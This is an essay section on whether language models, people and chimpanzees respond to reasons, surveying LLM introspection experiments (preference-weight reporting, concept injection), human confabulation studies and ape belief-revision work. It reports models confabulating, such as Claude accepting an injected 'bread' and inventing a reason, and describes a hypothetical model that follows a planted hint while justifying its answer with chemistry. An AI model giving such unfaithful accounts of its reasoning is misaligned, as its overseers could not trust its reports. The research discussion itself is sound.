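### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking models why they choose as they do. They invented 100 characters and gave each a random set of preferences. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute the researchers drew a weight w between −100 and 100, rescaled the attribute to a number x, and had Macbeth choose the condo with the higher total:

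score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise alike. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −54 + 15 = −39, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores −12 + 3 = −9, so he chooses the smaller one with lower ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then inferred the weights the models had learned from new choices. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Before this training, the models' reports had correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common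 sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made the models better at reporting weights that nobody had instilled, with GPT-4o going from 0.46 to 0.71.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly, in which case their descriptions could be accurate without introspection.

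Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside a network. They repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and found that it learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

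They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well. In each pair, one model reported its preferences accurately and the other didn't. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. In the accurate models, both depended most on layer 38 of the network. In the inaccurate ones, the reports depended most on layer 38 and the choices on layer 49. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. So the accurate models' reports were accurate partly because the same stored information produced both the reports and the choices. The parrot would fail this test if separate connections in its brain controlled its pecking and squawking.

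This is the best evidence so far that a model can report what drives its decisions, but the knowledge it shows is rather limited. The model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used that fact both to choose for him and to describe him. The researchers also picked this dislike at random, so the training contained no reason against high ceilings for the model to report.

### Noticing an inserted concept

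Lindsey changed a model's internal state directly. To find the pattern of activity that represents a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity when he asked it to tell him about dust, then subtracted its average activity when he made the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern to its activity.

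At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. None of the production models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

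Several groups tried to repeat the result in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B detected an injection 53.9% of the time at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had been imperfectly reading the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is.

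They also found that the injections made Qwen more willing to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so at this setting its willingness to agree doesn't explain all of those reports.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect tampering with their activity or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the text was responsible, they couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues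 point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network got too large would detect injections well without representing anything about the network's thoughts.

The effect vanished in smaller models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across a large set of paired trials, an altered run had a 50.07% chance of getting a higher detection score than an unaltered one, where guessing gives 50%. The information was still present in the models' activity, since a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read that activity, detected whether Ferrara had intervened with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained specifically to report such changes made almost no mistakes.

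*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a model may need to do to report correctly on its own activity. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed its activity on one of them, and then had to say which one. By the end of its initial training, it was right 89.6% of the time. But even in a network with random weights, a probe could identify the sentence 37.2% of the time, when chance was about 11%. The effects of a disturbance therefore spread through the network without any training, and the model only has to learn to detect them.

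### Observing a state and making up one's mind

Even if future models passed all these tests perfectly, a Kantian could still say that they had passed the wrong ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* says that philosophers traditionally understood introspection as an inward gaze at one's own mental states. Philosophers who say that responding to reasons requires self-consciousness usually mean the self-knowledge that comes from making up one's mind. Carol decides what to believe about the fire by considering the alarm and the engineer, and so knows what she believes without looking inward. A model that detects "dust" in its activity is more like the man in Marcus's example who has to infer what he thinks of his brother, because it has found a thought in itself without considering whether to think it.

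The two kinds of self-knowledge lead to opposite assessments of the same experiment. Binder's critics object that a model may predict its answer by answering the question again, which would be a shortcut in a test of inner observation. But people know their own beliefs in much the same way, by considering the question itself, so the shortcut is close to what Boyle calls for. It is incomplete because a model that works out the third letter of an answer hasn't thereby committed itself to that answer, and could still give a different one.

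Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes nearest to testing whether a model stands by what it has said. He showed Opus 4.1 an unrelated sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted "bread" into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity while it read the sentence, it often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation of why it had thought of bread. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, had less effect. The model was apparently checking the reply against its earlier activity.

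The ability to distinguish one's own conclusions from other people's is useful, because a thinker without it would have trouble taking responsibility for any of them. But the model accepted "bread" because it found a trace of it and produced the reason afterwards, whereas a person who stands by a conclusion does so because she thinks the reason is a good one.

*Asymmetric Communication* accepts that models may monitor themselves reliably, but argues that this establishes only a causal link between a state and a report. A report becomes a commitment only within a practice of the kind Brandom describes, and the paper holds that no behavioural evidence could show that a model has a place in one. If so, no experiment on a model alone could settle whether it is answerable to others. Experiments can still show whether it can do what a person does when challenged.

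### A test of standing by a conclusion

Imagine an assistant that keeps track of a firm's unpaid invoices. On Monday it finds a bank transfer from "J. Patel" and concludes that a customer called Jaya Patel has paid. On Wednesday it learns that the transfer came from a different J. Patel. Jaya may still have paid in cash, so this is undercutting evidence. An assistant that had made up its mind for reasons should respond like this:

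| Monday's conclusion | What it rested on | What should happen on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Jaya has paid | The transfer | The assistant withdraws it |
| She needs no reminder | That she has paid | The assistant withdraws it too |
| She is still in business | The transfer, and an order she placed last week | The assistant keeps it, a little less confidently |
| She has moved office | An email from her | The assistant keeps it |

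The message should mention only the transfer, so that the assistant has to work out what else is affected. On other trials, it should get a similar-looking message about another customer, or a complaint from the manager that contains no information. If it also withdraws its conclusions on those trials, it is responding to the tone of the message or to being challenged.

Since the 1970s, programs called truth maintenance systems have been able to do the bookkeeping in this table by recording what each conclusion rests on and withdrawing the conclusion when its support goes. Few people would say that these programs make up their minds, partly because they can't assess whether one thing really supports another. The test therefore needs a second part, based on Burge's argument that judging one's own belief unreasonable must bear on it immediately. Without telling the assistant anything new about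 the transfer, the researchers ask whether it was sound to infer from the name "J. Patel" that Jaya had paid. If the assistant answers that the inference was careless because the name is common, it should stop treating her as having paid, without waiting for an instruction. If it still leaves her off the list for reminders, it has assessed its own conclusion much as it might have assessed someone else's.

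Researchers could also use the test to check whether a model knows which consideration led to its answer. Suppose a planted hint attributes an answer to a professor, and the model switches to that answer but defends it with an argument from chemistry. The researchers then tell the model that the professor never expressed an opinion. A model that knows it relied on the professor should reconsider its answer, while one that has mistaken its own argument for the reason will see no need to, because the correction doesn't affect the chemistry. To be sure that this second model had relied on the professor, the researchers would have to run the question many times without the hint and check that the model rarely gave that answer.

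## Whether humans and other animals meet the standard

People would often fail that test too. Suppose a manager hires an applicant because he thinks she went to his old university, but says he hired her for her references. If he then learns that she studied somewhere else, he will see no need to reconsider. So if a false explanation shows that a chatbot doesn't respond to reasons, perhaps the manager doesn't either. Yet even an amoeba acts rationally in some sense when it follows chemical signals to food, as Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out. If a standard excludes most human thought, failing it doesn't set machines apart from people, but if it is loose enough to include the amoeba, almost any machine will meet it.

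### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

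In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also cite Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. People denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how Latané and Darley phrased the question. Ben might also deny that his colleagues had influenced him.

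Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing what did. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant in four ways. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then reported how each detail had affected their judgements, while outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

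| Judgement | Women's reports and the real effects | Women's reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where outsiders could guess the effects just as well. But each correlation compares group averages for only five details, which is very little data. Critics who reanalysed the study found evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* also objects to treating the similarity between the two groups as evidence that the women lacked access. People can reach the same answer in different ways, as when one person tells the time from a clock and another from the sun.

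The stocking study is open to a different objection. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that shoppers compared the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was at least as good. If so, position affected the choice only because shoppers used a fairly sensible method of comparison. This doesn't explain why they said their pair was better, but Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, argues that any reason they gave was bound to be wrong, since the pairs were identical and there was no good reason to prefer one. Antony compares the study to testing colour vision in dim light. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

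Later work upheld the finding that people can sincerely explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time people didn't notice the swap. They explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding, sometimes mentioning features that weren't in the photograph they had chosen.

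People report what drove their choices much more accurately when they have clear preferences and pay attention to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. The researchers inferred from the choices how heavily each person weighed each attribute, then compared this with what the person reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, but 0.57 when people chose between films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

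Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did worse than that person by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people weren't relying only on common sense or on inferences from their own choices. The task was fairly easy for about half of those choosing homes, because they had considered only one attribute, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers had also told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, something shoppers rarely do.

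### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see on the right. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not received the image of the snow. Yet when they asked him about the shovel, he explained that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

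P.S. could have said that he didn't know, but he made up an explanation, as Claude did when it accepted the word "bread" as its own. His choice was still sensible, because a shovel goes with snow. If guidance by the right considerations is enough, he may have responded to a reason that he couldn't report. On Boyle's view, the snow was not among P.S.'s grounds, because he couldn't have offered it in answer to "why?"

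This may not apply to people with intact brains, since surgery had cut the route by which P.S. would normally have learned about the snow. Such patients are also few, and they differ. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two who could report objects anywhere in view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Still, the case of P.S. shows that a person can lack the relevant information and give an explanation without sensing that anything is missing.

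### Julie and Mark

In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked 30 people about stories written to describe offensive but harmless acts. In the best known, Julie and her brother Mark sleep together once while travelling, use contraception, and keep it secret. When people objected that a child might have genetic defects or that the two might get hurt, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled this out. Many still insisted that it was wrong but could not say why, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. He took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

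Haidt's team never published the study in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, set out to measure the effect properly. In two of their studies, 20% and 16% of participants admitted they had no reasons. These figures rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers included people who only made unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong".

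Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most of these people did have reasons. Some didn't believe the affair would be harmless, and others thought incest was wrong whatever its effects. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed such a reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that when people agree with a reason they are offered, this doesn't show that their judgement rests on it. They also checked whether people mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it to other cases. Few people did so consistently when the reason was harm, and some dumbfounding remained.

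The effect seems real, but it occurs in a minority of people, in cases chosen to be difficult. It is also weaker evidence against the claim that people respond to reasons than it first appears. Huckleberry Finn couldn't have said why helping Jim was right either, and someone who admits she can't find her reason is at least not inventing one.

### Rattling cups

In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, Call tested 30 apes (bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans) with two cups, one of which contained food. When he shook both cups, the apes chose the one that rattled, but they might have just liked the noise. When he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound, the apes as a group chose the other one. They had neither seen nor heard any food, so they seem to have worked out where it was by exclusion.

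Call tested the obvious associative explanations. The apes were not generally attracted to noisy cups, did not avoid shaken cups that stayed silent, and did not learn what the sound meant during the study. They also did not use an arbitrary sound paired with the food, such as a tap on the baited cup. Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the rattle. This fits the results well, though only nine individuals did better than chance with both sight and sound. The comparison with tapping is also less decisive than it looks, because captive apes have probably heard food rattle in containers many times, while taps have rarely been informative.

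Species differ in which signs they use best to find hidden food. In *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues found that apes did better with physical signs such as rattling, while dogs did better with human gestures such as pointing.

### The stone in the box

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked whether chimpanzees also change their minds sensibly. Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, consisted of five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each experiment involved between 15 and 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The first four results could have fairly simple explanations.

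| Experiment | What the chimpanzees learned | What they did | A simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Evidence for one box, then weaker or stronger evidence for another | Switched more often when the first evidence was the weaker | They rank signs by how often each has led to food |
| 3 | Strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for a second and none for a third, after which the first box disappeared | Mostly chose the second | The same ranking |
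| 4 | The same rattle again, or a new sign such as another piece of food dropping in | Switched more often for the new sign | They had got used to the rattle, or wanted the box with more food |

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes the fifth experiment, which used undercutting evidence. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and chose it. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after seeing the stone or the picture, with no detectable difference between the two versions. Krywko (2025) reports in *The evolution of rationality* that, according to Engelmann, the chimpanzees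 followed the evidence in about 80% of cases and about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

The comparisons make it unlikely that the chimpanzees relied on a simple association. If finding something inedible put them off a box, the leaf should have put them off too. If they were attracted to anything that looked like an apple, they should have stayed with the picture. They apparently connected the stone to the noise it explained.

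It is less clear that the chimpanzees treated the noise as no longer being evidence of food. A chimpanzee that assumed the box held only one object could have taken the stone as evidence that there was no food in it. Letting the chimpanzee choose between that box and one it knew nothing about would test this. It should have no preference if it had only lost its evidence for food, but should choose the other box if it thought the first held none.

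Success on such tasks doesn't separate people from other animals. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested how two-year-old children, dogs and pigs respond to an unreliable source, and found that all three responded unselectively. A standard that required a selective response might therefore admit many adult chimpanzees and exclude some children.

### What the chimpanzees have in mind

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argued in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009) that some animals can act for reasons. The reasons for which people act are mostly facts about their surroundings, not facts about their own minds. Carol, for example, stays at her desk because an engineer is testing the alarm. An animal that can notice facts and act in light of them can therefore act for reasons too. Reflecting on reasons helps in assessing them but is not necessary for having them. On this view, a chimpanzee's reason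 for switching boxes could be that a stone made the noise.

Susan Hurley, in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), argued that an animal may be able to act for reasons only in some settings. She discussed Sheba, a chimpanzee who had learned numerals. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, she received the other. She kept pointing to the larger amount and getting the smaller one. When numerals replaced the sweets, she pointed to the smaller number and got more. Hurley called these settings "islands of practical rationality". Within an island, an animal can choose different means to the same end and can make mistakes, even if it can't apply its reasoning elsewhere.

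McDowell would reply that Sheba and the other chimpanzees track evidence without taking it *as* evidence, because they cannot step back and assess it. Engelmann disagrees, and told Scientific American that their behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. But the thought "a stone made that noise" is enough to make a chimpanzee switch, and that thought is about the box. The chimpanzee need not also think "what I heard was no evidence of food", which is about its own grounds. As McGrath argued about the pollster, an inference can lose its support even if the thinker has no view about her own thinking.

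Other experiments come closer to testing for the second kind of thought. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) let apes and children choose between a larger and a smaller reward in windowed boxes. As *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes, the researchers then turned the boxes so that lenses could change how big the rewards looked. When the new view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-olds looked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not.

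In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) offered chimpanzees a smaller but certain reward after they had picked a cup. The chimpanzees accepted it more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. These animals behave as if they know how good their grounds for a choice are. However, they might behave this way without thinking about their own beliefs. An ape might look again because two views of a box conflict, or take the certain reward because food in the cup seems only half likely.

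When a partner disagreed by pointing to the other box, the children tended to check again, even at three, but the chimpanzees took no notice. In Schleihauf's later work, chimpanzees did respond to a competitor's choice, depending on who had the better evidence. Schleihauf thinks that giving and asking for reasons may be what makes people special. On Brandom's view, lacking that practice would leave the chimpanzees outside the space of reasons, however well they did in the tests with stones.

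### Judging machines no more harshly than people

People follow irrelevant cues and give false explanations for what they do, yet we don't conclude that they never respond to reasons. This suggests that we can't draw that conclusion about a machine merely because it follows a planted hint and then justifies its answer with chemistry instead of mentioning the hint.

This is right, but it only removes an objection. A broken calculator and a tired accountant may make the same mistake, but that doesn't show that the calculator understands accounts. The argument also depends on people and machines failing equally badly, which we have to check for each ability. In the condo experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, for instance, language models that had practised reported what drove their choices about as accurately as people did with the homes and films.

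Holding chimpanzees and language models to the same standard doesn't make the same behaviour equally good evidence in both. A chimpanzee that gives up on a box because of a stone has probably had few similar experiences, and nobody has explained the problem to it. A language model given a written version has read many stories about misleading noises, so it would have to solve a less familiar problem for its success to be equally good evidence. But researchers can run the model thousands of times and alter its internal states, which they can't do with a chimpanzee.

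A Kantian can again reply that the standard concerns a *capacity*, which the shoppers had even though they didn't use it well that day. Antony's point about dim light and the more accurate reports that Morris and colleagues obtained in better conditions both support this reply. But the capacity has to make a difference in some situation. A shopper who learns about the effect of position can ask somebody to shuffle the stockings and then look again. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew about such influences would try to correct for them.

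We can ask the same of a machine. Suppose a model has scored 50 job applications, and researchers tell it that it gives higher scores to those it reads last. If it can assess its own judgements, it should find a way to check, for instance by scoring the applications again in a different order, and change only the scores that depend on the order. The researchers should also tell this to a model without the bias, which should run the check, find nothing and keep its scores. If it lowers the last few anyway, it is responding to what the researchers seem to expect.

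Training a model on this particular test would make its success harder to interpret, because the model might pass using a narrow skill without having the general capacity. Some coaching seems fair, since parents and teachers teach people to check their judgements. But the model should then be able to apply what it has learned to another kind of bias, such as favouring applicants who write the way it does.
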